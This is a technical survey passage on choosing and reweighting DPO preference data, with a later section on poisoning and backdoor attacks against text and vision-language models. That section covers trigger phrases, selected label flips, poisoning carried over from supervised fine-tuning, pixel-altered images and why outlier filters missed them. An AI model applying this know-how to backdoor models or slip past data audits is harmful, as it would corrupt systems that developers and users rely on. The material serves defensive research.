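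Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that text-only models learned better from preference pairs with medium influence than from those with the highest influence. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence, continued DPO on each third, and tested on 300 other pairs. Training on the middle third steadily improved the test loss and the average margin, while training on the low-influence third raised the loss and made the margin negative.

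When the model was trained on the high-influence third of the pairs, the test loss fell and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. This can happen when a few pairs gain very large margins while many others lose a little. Raising $\beta M$ from 10 to 20 on one pair barely reduces its loss, while lowering it from 1 to −1 on another raises that pair's loss from 0.31 to 1.31. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was overfitting to the kind of answer preferred in the validation set, and they recommend keeping only pairs of medium influence.

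Computing the influence of those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one H100 processor for a model with only a billion parameters, so the method replaces influence with two scores that are faster to compute. One is the implicit margin. The other, LossDiff, is the loss on a pair under the current model minus the loss under a copy trained on the validation set, so it is large when validation training helps with that pair. Computing both took five minutes. The method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both scores, which was 52–64% of the data, depending on the model.

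DPO on the selected 64% of the data produced a Llama-3.1-8B model that beat its supervised starting point on 84.0% of UltraFeedback test prompts. The win rate was 77.6% with all the data, 74.8% with a random 64%, and 82.7% with data selected by an external reward model. The paper's reported average gain of 11.4% over full-data training for this model is relative, equal to about nine percentage points.

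Most of the discarded pairs were probably labelled correctly. Training on them alone still gave a win rate of 64.3%, whereas mostly wrong labels should have pushed it below 50%. Which pairs were useful also varied by model, and the selections overlapped more for models from the same family.

This approach is attractive for noisy safety data because a small, trusted validation set could guide selection from a large, untrusted one. These experiments didn't test that, because the validation set was a fifth of the same dataset. If most labels for one kind of harm are flipped, most of its validation labels will be too, and the flipped pairs will seem helpful. Experts would need to check the validation labels by hand. With 3,000 pairs spread evenly over SPA-VL's 53 kinds of harm, each kind would have about 57.

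Similarity and influence score each pair separately, so a selection could fill up with near-copies. One could instead choose a set that covers as many directions as possible in the model's internal representation, which should protect rare kinds of request. But coverage doesn't depend on whether labels are right, so the labels need a separate check. A flipped pair on an unusual subject would look valuable because few others resemble it.

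### NaPO: a loss that gives up on stubborn pairs

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO) in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*. They wanted LLaVA-1.5 to stop relying on the text alone or the picture alone. They made new rejected answers by hiding either the image or the question from the model and recording what it wrote. Some of these "rejected" answers are correct anyway. For example, a model that can't see the picture may still guess correctly that a bear is brown.

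With $p = \sigma(\beta M)$ as the model's probability for the recorded preference, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the DPO loss, $-\log p$. At $q = 1$ it is $1-p$, which can't exceed 1 however low a probability the model assigns to the labeled preference.

Differentiating gives each pair a weight of $\beta\,p^{\,q}(1-p)$. The factor $p^{\,q}$ is small when the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label, so such pairs lose influence. If correct and flipped copies of a pair share one margin, as in the earlier calculations, one flipped label cancels $\exp(2(1-q))$ correct labels at $\beta M = 2$. With a share $e$ of labels flipped, the push towards the better answer stops at $\beta M = \frac{1}{1-q}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.

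| $q$ | Weight of a correct pair at $\beta M = 2$ | Weight of a flipped copy | Correct labels cancelled by one flip | $\beta M$ where the push stops with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | Never |

So the loss should tolerate random flips better than ordinary DPO does. But like the *Unbiased Alignment* loss, it is overconfident where people disagree and gives little weight to rare but correct labels.

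Zhang, Tang and colleagues set $q$ automatically. They labelled 100 of the generated answers by hand and saw that the mistaken pairs tended to have smaller margins. They therefore use

$$q = 1 - \sigma(\alpha\,\psi)$$

where $\psi$ is the implicit margin including $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For answers written without the image, $\psi$ uses the average log-probability per token, and for answers written without the question, it uses the total. The total probably works there because the mistaken and valid answers differ greatly in length.

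Although the idea came from differences between pairs, $\psi$ is averaged over each training batch, so every pair of the same type in a batch gets the same $q$. $\psi$ starts at 0.5, when all margins are zero, and falls as margins grow, which makes the loss more like ordinary DPO later in training. If neural networks memorise individual errors late in training, as some evidence suggests, the protection weakens at the stage when they are most likely to memorise them.

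The full method raised two scores on VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model overrides the picture with its prior beliefs, by 19.5 and 18.6 points compared with DPO. Those gains combine the new data, the new loss and a scheme for balancing the different kinds of pair. A fairer test of the loss uses the original RLAIF-V data for both methods:

| Loss on RLAIF-V | VLind-Bench, commonsense bias (higher is better) | VLind-Bench, language prior (higher is better) | Object HalBench, responses with invented objects |
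|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| NaPO | 48.3 | 22.3 | 26.7% |

The new loss reduced hallucination and improved one bias score but slightly worsened the other. The balancing scheme is also fragile. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues used NaPO for the original pairs as well as the new ones, with balancing on, the full method's two VLind-Bench scores fell from 58.9 to 21.9 and from 44.0 to 21.1. They didn't add label noise on purpose, so the experiments don't show how much noise the loss can withstand.

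### DA-DPO: less training on easy pairs

Difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO) addresses nearly the opposite problem. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMs overfit to pairs whose answers differ obviously and learn too little from subtle ones. In their tests on held-out pairs, ordinary DPO raised the margins of easy pairs much faster than those of hard ones.

They estimate difficulty with two existing models. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, gives one gap between the chosen and rejected answers. LLaVA-1.5 gives another, which is the reference log-probability margin. DA-DPO converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1 according to where it falls in the dataset, then averages the two numbers, giving more weight to the model that agrees with the labels more often. Calling the result $s$, with high values for easy pairs, the loss is

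$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((1+s)\,\beta M\big)$$

So an easy pair trains with up to twice the $\beta$ of a hard one. This gives easy pairs more weight at first and less later, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as reducing their weight. A pair's weight is $(1+s)\,\beta\,\sigma(-(1+s)\beta M)$, so at $M = 0$ the easiest pairs have twice the weight of the hardest. At equal margins, they keep more weight until $\beta M$ reaches 0.88, and by $\beta M = 2$ they have less than a third as much. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, after which they have little effect on training.

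It doesn't protect against wrong labels. Flipping an easy pair reverses both gaps, so the pair looks hard. In the extreme case, where $s$ is 1 for the correct copy and 0 for the flipped one, one flipped label at $\beta M = 2$ cancels about 24 correct labels.

Qiu and colleagues also compared this reweighting with removing the easiest pairs. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers come from weakened images or inserted errors. SEED-Bench, like GQA, measures general visual question answering.

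| Training | Object HalBench, responses with invented objects | POPE (F1) | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 43.3% | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO without the easiest 10% | 39.0% | 84.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| DPO without the easiest 25% | 38.3% | 84.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| DPO without the easiest 50% | 42.7% | 85.5 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 45.3% | 84.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
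| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 39.7% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

DA-DPO preserved general ability much better than removal did, but it didn't clearly reduce hallucination more. The paper reports DA-DPO's Object HalBench rate as 37.7% in the filtering comparison, which would be the best in that table, but as 39.7% in the main results. If the main results are right, removing the easiest 10% or 25% worked slightly better on this test.

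The methods also differ in $\beta$. The scores $s$ average about a half, so DA-DPO's effective $\beta$ is around 0.3, three times that of the main DPO baseline. On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 35.7% for that baseline, 29.4% for DPO at $\beta = 0.3$ and 28.0% for DA-DPO, so a better $\beta$ would account for most of the improvement. DA-DPO's advantage on SEED-Bench remains large at every $\beta$ tested. The filtered runs apparently used the baseline's $\beta$, and no run removed the same number of pairs at random. The results therefore favour reweighting but aren't conclusive.

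### CW-DPO: rejected answers that are too easy

Cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO) bases its weights only on the rejected answer. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, are concerned about rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. Lowering that probability further teaches the model little. They argue that the lost probability goes mostly to the answer the model already favours, which makes the model overconfident.

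Their remedy multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CW}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - w\,h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level that counts as too easy, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes. In an invented example with $\ell_{\text{floor}} = -3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a plausible rejected answer at −1.5 per token has a weight of 0.95, while an absurd one at −5 has a weight of 0.02. For the pair with the absurd answer, training does little except raise the probability of the chosen answer.

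Supervised fine-tuning comes before this stage and includes a penalty involving some bad answers. According to the text, the penalty stops the model from suppressing these answers too much, but the formula does the opposite and penalises the model when they are too likely.

On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely image captions match human ones, compared with 136.9 for DPO. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, it scored 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Much of the improvement came from the first stage, which alone scored 140.7 on CIDEr and 72.9% on MMMU.

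Tests that remove one component at a time complicate the case for reweighting:

| Version | CIDEr | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |
| Fixed weight for rejected answers | 141.5 | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| Easiest rejected answers included | 137.4 | 73.4% | 87.4% |

The full method evidently removes the easiest rejected answers and reweights the rest, and on captions the removal mattered more than the reweighting. This is odd, because an extremely unlikely rejected answer should have a weight near zero, so adding it back should do little harm. Either the run that kept these answers also changed the weighting, or the weight doesn't reduce the effect of easy answers as much as the formula suggests.

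The training data may also be a poor test of the problem. GPT-4o made the rejected captions by changing small details in correct ones, so probably few of them were absurd. Zhang, Cai and colleagues assume that the labels are reliable and leave noisy preferences to future work.

### Removal and reweighting compared

The baseline below is ordinary DPO on all pairs, except for RoVRM. RoVRM's baseline is a random selection, and its reward model picks the best of eight answers.

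| Method | Model type | Pairs kept | Extra models | Hallucination | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoVRM selection | VLM | About 6% of text pairs, all image pairs | A briefly trained reward model | AMBER: 26.9% to 23.9% | LLaVA-Bench: 77.2 to 82.0 |
| Medium influence | Text | 52–64% | A copy trained on validation data | Not measured | Win rate: 77.6% to 84.0% |
| Removing easy pairs | VLM | 50–90% | CLIP and a VLM | Object HalBench: 43.3% to 38.3–42.7% | GQA up, SEED-Bench down |
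| NaPO | VLM | All | None | Object HalBench: 32.0% to 26.7% | Not measured |
| DA-DPO | VLM | All | CLIP and a VLM | Object HalBench: 43.3% to 39.7% | GQA and SEED-Bench up |
| CW-DPO | VLM | All but the easiest | None | Not measured | MMMU: 71.1% to 74.6% |

Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring BPO's 180,000 pairs for DA-DPO takes 0.7 hours with CLIP and 40 hours with the VLM on one A100 processor, compared with 242 hours to train a reward model and another 40 to use it. Developers can often skip the 242 hours by using an existing reward model, which reduces DA-DPO's advantage. However, the 40 hours of VLM scoring add almost no computation if the same VLM serves as the reference model. NaPO and CW-DPO need only quantities that DPO already computes, but both have settings to tune.

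Removing pairs shortens the final training run, which reweighting does not, but selecting the pairs can take more time than removal saves. Medium-influence selection needs a training run on the main data and another on the validation data, together about one full pass. That is more than it saves by training for two passes on 64% of the pairs. As with BeeS, selection saves time mainly when developers reuse the selected pairs.

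Unlike removal, reweighting can also let a pair that looks wrong early in training regain its influence later, if the weights change during training, as they do in NaPO, CW-DPO and CompassDPO. DA-DPO fixes its difficulty scores before training, so an error in them persists, but its effect is limited because no pair's $\beta$ more than doubles.

None of these weights were designed with refusals in mind. Under NaPO, a flipped safety pair, in which the harmful answer is marked "chosen", starts with the same weight as any other pair and loses weight if correct labels on similar requests outnumber it. DA-DPO could treat the same pair as easy, because the harmful answer may describe the picture, which raises its CLIP score, and a VLM that rarely refuses may assign it a higher probability than the refusal. The pair would then have up to twice the normal weight at the start of training.

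CW-DPO would reduce the push against the refusal only if the refusal had a low average log-probability per token. Stock refusals are predictable after the first few words, so the average could be fairly high even for a model that almost never begins a refusal.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs

These methods contradict each other on which examples are the problem. DA-DPO and CW-DPO target easy examples. NaPO reduces the influence of pairs that conflict with the model, which are hard pairs by most definitions, and BeeS and Selective DPO remove them. Medium-influence selection and P²-DPO remove examples at both extremes.

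Part of the disagreement comes from different training goals. The text studies mostly measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general questions, and pairs with a clear difference in quality teach that well. To reduce hallucination, the model must learn to notice details, such as whether there are four planes or six. Once it can reject wildly wrong descriptions, more examples of them don't teach it to notice such details.

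The source of the pairs probably matters more. In UltraFeedback, a language model rated answers from different models, so a close pair may be a near tie with an unreliable label. VaPR creates rejected answers by inserting errors, so its pairs are close but the labels are almost certainly right. With NaPO's masked answers, a rejected answer that resembles the chosen one may well be correct, so closeness is a sign of a bad label.

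The source can't explain everything, because DA-DPO also lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER when the training data was VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled, or a dataset labelled by people. Which pairs count as hard also depends on the scorer. Qiu and colleagues split BPO into quarters by difficulty and trained LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary DPO on each. The table shows the share of Object HalBench responses that contain invented objects.

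| Quarter of the data | Difficulty estimated by CLIP | Difficulty estimated by LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second hardest | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Second easiest | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Easiest | 52.7% | 46.3% |

They conclude that the second-hardest quarter helps most and suspect that the hardest quarter contains wrong labels, including cases where the "rejected" answer is correct. The results with LLaVA's scores fit this, but with CLIP's scores the hardest quarter did best, so the pairs that CLIP scores as hardest seem to be useful more often than mislabelled.

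Safety data contains two kinds of hard pair. ContraSafe-VL's pairs are hard because the right answer depends on the picture, and a model needs such pairs. SPA-VL's pairs with two acceptable refusals are hard because one refusal may be no better than the other. A rule that raises or lowers the weight of all hard pairs will give one of these groups the wrong weight. Before choosing a rule, developers could read about a hundred of the pairs their scorer ranks as hardest and count how many are mislabeled.

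## Poisoning attacks on preference data, and the filters tried against them

Reading a hundred hard pairs is a good way to find honest mistakes, which are most common among pairs that are difficult to label. It can miss poisoned pairs, because an attacker can put them where nobody would look. Most experiments with planted preference pairs use text models. DPOison-VL, the attack on vision-language models described below, leaves no wrong labels in the data, so checking the labels would not reveal it.

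### What an attacker can change

Attackers differ in how they can change the data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies how few new pairs an attacker must add to bring the trained model close to a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. Other attackers also edit the prompts whose labels they flip, usually by adding a short phrase called a trigger. The trained model then behaves normally unless a prompt contains the trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor.

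An attacker who uses a trigger needs to flip far fewer labels, because the errors are concentrated in the prompts that contain it. Even if the attacker flips only 1% of all labels, every label on those prompts is wrong.

A trigger phrase is also a weakness because anyone can see it in the data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an early attack on RLHF, used no trigger word and argued that reviewers can easily find artificial ones. An annotator who only marks preferences may be unable to edit prompts to insert a trigger.

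### Poison rates in text models

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested both kinds of flip on DPO. They trained three text models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 pairs. Some attacks flipped random pairs, and others flipped pairs chosen for their effect on training. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Llama 2's answers to prompts with the trigger.

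| Poison rate | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Chosen pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Chosen pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The best-known result is that poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, does as much harm as poisoning 4–5% at random. On one measure this holds after five epochs, but after two epochs the selected 0.5% had almost no effect. On a second measure, which uses a reward model trained on clean data, the selected 0.5% did less harm than the random 4% even after five epochs. Selecting the pairs clearly helps the attacker, but the reduction in poisoned data is less dependable than the best-known result suggests.

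The attacker also needs to know which model the developer will train, because the most influential pairs differ between models. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either.

The attack needed far more poisoned data without a trigger. Flipping the preference labels on a selected 25% of the pairs did about as much harm as flipping them on a random 50%, the rate at which labels carry no information.

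*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 text models. One attack altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company or political subject. Averaged over four such targets, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and by 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion.

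Changing only the trigger phrase raised the result for one company on Llama-3-8B from about 5 points to 97, so nobody can give a single poison rate below which preference data is safe.

Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises in a straight line with the poison rate, and they conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. Their own fit suggests otherwise for small amounts. For Llama-3-8B and one company, it gives

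$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention the company and $r$ is the poison rate. If the logarithm is natural, $f$ is 0.06% without poison, 0.12% at a poison rate of 0.5%, and 4.5% at 3%. Growth of this kind is slow at first and steep later.

In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers on prompts with a trigger, to make the model less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appears. They tried it on Llama-2-7B with several training losses. With DPO, the model's average score on the two qualities, as rated by a reward model, fell by 30.0 points. With robust DPO, which corrects for a known flip rate, it fell by 28.6 points, roughly as expected from the algebra. The drop was smallest with IPO, at 22.7 points, but the model's behaviour without the trigger also moved further from that of a cleanly trained model.

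Deleting known trigger phrases from users' prompts might not be enough either. When Llama-3-8B was trained on poisoned prompts that gave the year as 2024 or 2025, its helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 on prompts that gave those years. The score was 28 on prompts that gave the year as 2026, which never appeared in training.

### Poison left over from an earlier stage

An attacker may also poison the data for supervised fine-tuning, which usually precedes preference training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested poisoning at both stages on four text models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger gave an attack success rate above 90% before preference training.

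DPO on clean pairs then brought the ASR close to zero, but the backdoor remained dormant and made the next attack easier. On the smallest model, poisoning only the preference pairs required a rate of 2% to reach 100% ASR. When 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) were also poisoned, poisoning no more than 1% of the preference pairs brought the ASR close to 100%.

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because checking either stage alone understates the risk. They also report that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget between the stages. However, their percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is 22 examples, while half a percent of the preference data would be about 200, so the split attack also used fewer examples.

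These studies imply that auditing the preference pairs isn't enough for VLMs. A few dozen bad examples in LLaVA-style instruction data could still affect the model even if it passes its safety tests after DPO. None of these studies tested this with images.

### Correct labels, altered pictures

All these text attacks leave evidence a careful reader could notice, such as a harmful answer marked "chosen" or a phrase that doesn't belong. With DPOison-VL, Jian and Yang tried to avoid leaving such evidence by changing only the images' pixels.

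The experiments used four VLMs: Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with 1 and 8 billion. The clean training data had 12,283 pairs meant to reduce hallucination, so a poison rate of 2% means 246 poisoned pairs and 5% means 614. In the three recognition tasks, the poisoned pairs were meant to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, call red cars blue, and call red traffic lights green. Each test used 200 unaltered photographs not used in training.

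The comparison with label flips is the most useful part of the study. In the label-flip version, the planted pairs showed unaltered photographs of the target, such as red lights, with the correct answer marked "rejected". These flips are aimed at one subject, unlike the random flips in the noise experiments. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Training data | Trump named as Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
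|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random changes to pixels | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Flipped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Altered pictures, correct labels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

Jian and Yang's attack and label flipping seem equally effective. Jian and Yang stress that their attack did better on cars, but the difference is 2.5 points, or five photographs out of 200, and label flipping did better on the other two tasks. Equal effectiveness is still worrying, because it means an attacker loses almost nothing by keeping every label correct.

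The poisoned models still answered other questions normally. Qwen3-VL-2B recognised Biden in 86.0% of photographs of him, compared with 88.5% after clean training, and its accuracy on blue cars rose from 90.0% to 97.8%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, 5% poison for the car task produced an attack success rate of 86.0%, while the GQA score was 61.1, compared with 60.8 after clean training. The larger Qwen model was more vulnerable than the smaller one on cars but less vulnerable on traffic lights, so size gives no clear protection here either.

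In a fourth task, which is closer to harmful advice, the goal was to make the model describe junk food in pictures as healthy. With 2% poison, the ASR was 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. With 5% poison, the ASR on InternVL3.5-8B rose to 73.5%.

At a poison rate of 8%, the attack still worked after longer training of five epochs, though it weakened somewhat on cars.

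None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the study doesn't show that altered pictures can remove a VLM's refusals. Refusals have to cover many subjects and phrasings, so they may be harder to change than a model's answer about the colour of a light. The attack could still affect safety when the right answer depends on recognising something in the picture. A model that mistakes a dangerous object for a harmless one may help with a request it would otherwise decline.

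### How realistic is the attack?

The attacker in these experiments has the exact model that the developer will train. That is plausible for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not for a company's private one. To test the attack without that access, Jian and Yang trained the other three models on the pictures they had altered for Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Model trained | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
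|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

With the same pairs and unaltered pictures, the ASR was never above 0.5%, so the altered pixels caused the errors. Transfer is much weaker than a direct attack, but a model that misreads four in ten red lights is not usable. The low figure for Trump on InternVL3.5-8B needs context because that model often refuses to identify people. After the same training, it correctly named Biden in only 12.0% of his own photographs.

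Jian and Yang call the changes to the pictures imperceptible. They support this with image-similarity scores, some example pictures, and a language model's judgment that the altered images still show the same thing. They don't report asking people to pick out the altered photographs. Reviewers who skim thousands of images would probably miss the changes, but someone who compared a picture with its original might notice them.

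The planted pairs may also be easier to notice as a group. All 614 pairs for the car task came from at most 232 photographs, and they appear to ask the same question. The clean data consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, so hundreds of near-identical questions about the colour of a car would stand out. Counting repeated questions and pictures takes very little effort, though it might be less effective if an attacker reworded the questions or if a larger dataset contained many legitimate ones like them.

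### Resizing, cropping and compression

Altered pixels have to survive any preprocessing the developer applies to the images before training. Jian and Yang tested two common kinds of preprocessing on Qwen3-VL-2B, with poison rates from 1% to 8%.

The first defense was image augmentation, which replaced each poisoned picture with a randomly resized or cropped version. The attack on Trump's identity still reached an attack success rate of about 90% at a 3% poison rate, and the traffic-light attack did about as well at 4%. Augmentation mostly raised the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needed.

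This test may understate what augmentation can do, because it made only one new version of each poisoned image before training began. Developers often take a new crop each time an image is used in training, which would make the altered pixels less likely to have the same effect each time. It is unknown whether that would be enough.

The second filter was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people barely notice. After compression, the red-car attack had limited success even at high poison rates. The traffic-light attack needed more poison but still succeeded often, and the attack on Trump's identity remained strong at moderate poison rates. Clean accuracy stayed stable, so compression is worth using, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will stop a particular attack.

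### Why outlier filters failed

Another approach is to filter out poisoned images before training. Jian and Yang used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numerical features, then ran three filters that flag unusual images. They tested the filters on the two colour tasks.

The simplest filter, k-Distance, flags an image if even its nearest neighbours are far away. SLOF (simplified local outlier factor) compares that distance with the distances around the neighbours, so that it doesn't flag an image merely for being in a sparse region. DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection) also adjusts for the number of directions in which the data varies locally. The table shows the share of poisoned images each filter caught.

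| Filter | CLIP version | Caught when flagging 5% of the data | Caught when flagging 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| SLOF | Larger | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| SLOF | Smaller | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| DAO | Larger | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| DAO | Smaller | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| k-Distance | Larger | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| k-Distance | Smaller | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Even the best result has little practical value. If a developer had 12,283 clean pairs and 614 poisoned ones, discarding the 10% that SLOF flags would remove about 79 poisoned pairs and 1,200 clean ones, and the poison rate would fall from 5.0% to 4.8%.

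Flagging 10% of the data at random would catch about 10% of the poisons, but in one of the worst results, k-Distance caught only 0.3%. So the poisoned pictures were much less isolated than ordinary ones, probably because they all showed the same subject and some were near-copies of each other. Flagging unusually crowded groups might work better, although it would also flag any subject that is legitimately common in the data. Jian and Yang didn't try this.

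Filters that judge the quality of examples have a similar weakness. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied text-only supervised fine-tuning and found that these filters remove many openly harmful examples, but some of the examples they keep still weaken safety.

### What a margin filter would see

Jian and Yang didn't test a margin filter, so this example is inference. A planted pair might have a photograph of a green light, with "green" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. A reward model that takes the image as input should score "green" well above "red", which gives a large positive external margin. A small model after some DPO should also score "green" higher, so BeeS would rank the pair near the top.

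A filter could therefore make the poisoning worse. If it kept the 10% of the data it rated best and all 246 poisons were among them, their share of the training set would rise from about 2% to about 20%. DA-DPO would probably treat such pairs as easy and give them up to twice the usual weight at the start of training. NaPO wouldn't help either, because these pairs don't conflict with the model.

There are two possible exceptions. The altered pixels might also distort the scorer's output and shrink the margin. A filter that removes both extremes, like the one in *P²-DPO*, might drop some poisons because the starting model already favours the right answer so strongly, but it would drop ordinary easy pairs for the same reason, so it wouldn't be detecting the attack.

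The flipped-label attack should be much easier to catch. Its planted pair shows a red light and marks "green" as chosen, so any competent scorer that takes the picture as input will score the chosen answer below the rejected one. A margin filter would probably stop this attack but not the other, although the two did nearly equal damage on Qwen3-VL-2B.

### Defences against chosen flips

Some defences come with proofs, but only for flipped labels in text data. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) work out which flips would do the most damage and limit the influence of those pairs, without trying to identify which labels are flipped.

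The calculation follows from the weights derived earlier. The weights of a correct pair and its flipped copy add up to $\beta$ at every margin, so a flip always changes the push by the same amount. In the simplified model that Yang, Xu and Lai analyse, training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, written $\psi$. The possible damage from flipping pair $i$ can then be computed before training:

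$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \rVert$$

Swapping the two answers doesn't change $s_i$, so an attacker can't hide a flip from this score.

Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight. For Trim-K with $N$ pairs, the average gradient differs from the one on the full clean dataset by at most

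$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming and $B$ is the shift caused by losing the removed pairs, even if all their labels were correct.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that trimming helps. Let $S$ be the sum of the $K$ removed scores. The paper's formula for the largest possible $B$ is $(K\delta + S)/N$. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $S/N$, which is smaller. Trimming therefore helps only if the actual $B$ is well below this maximum, which happens when training on the remaining pairs has much the same effect as training on the removed ones. Yang, Xu and Lai acknowledge that their theory doesn't rank the methods.

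In experiments on three text preference datasets, hard trimming helped most when the attack flipped high-scoring pairs. Soft trimming gave a smoother trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping useful data. Beyond the simplified model, the experiments covered only small nonlinear models.

Trim-K might remove many of the safety pairs that teach refusal, whether or not anyone has flipped them. The score is high when the two answers are very different, and a refusal and a harmful answer are about as different as two answers can be. Trim-K also offers no protection against DPOison-VL, because it is designed to limit flips and that attack uses none.

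An older defence, *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024), relies on redundancy. If many answers have been compared with one another, a few malicious results will conflict with the rest, and the method can recover the true ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its guarantee requires comparing more than 1,000 answers to cover even one corrupted result per answer. Most preference datasets compare far fewer. SPA-VL has only two answers to each question, so a flipped label can't be checked against other comparisons.

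*SAFER* (2025) instead breaks the reward model's internal activity into interpretable features, then uses them to find annotations that look wrong or have an unusually large effect. This might reveal flipped labels that contradict what the model has learned about safety, but the method would find little to flag in a correctly labelled picture of a green light.

### Testing the trained model

DPOison-VL is easier to detect than a backdoor because it needs no trigger, so the damage shows up on ordinary photographs. Anyone who tested the poisoned Qwen3-VL-2B on a few dozen red traffic lights would notice that it called almost all of them green. General benchmarks missed this because they contain few such pictures.

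A developer could test the model on the same large set of labelled photographs before and after preference training and list the subjects on which correct answers became wrong. The developer has to compare the results subject by subject, because averages over the whole set would hide the problem. This test would find only attacks on subjects in the set, and it would miss a backdoor unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

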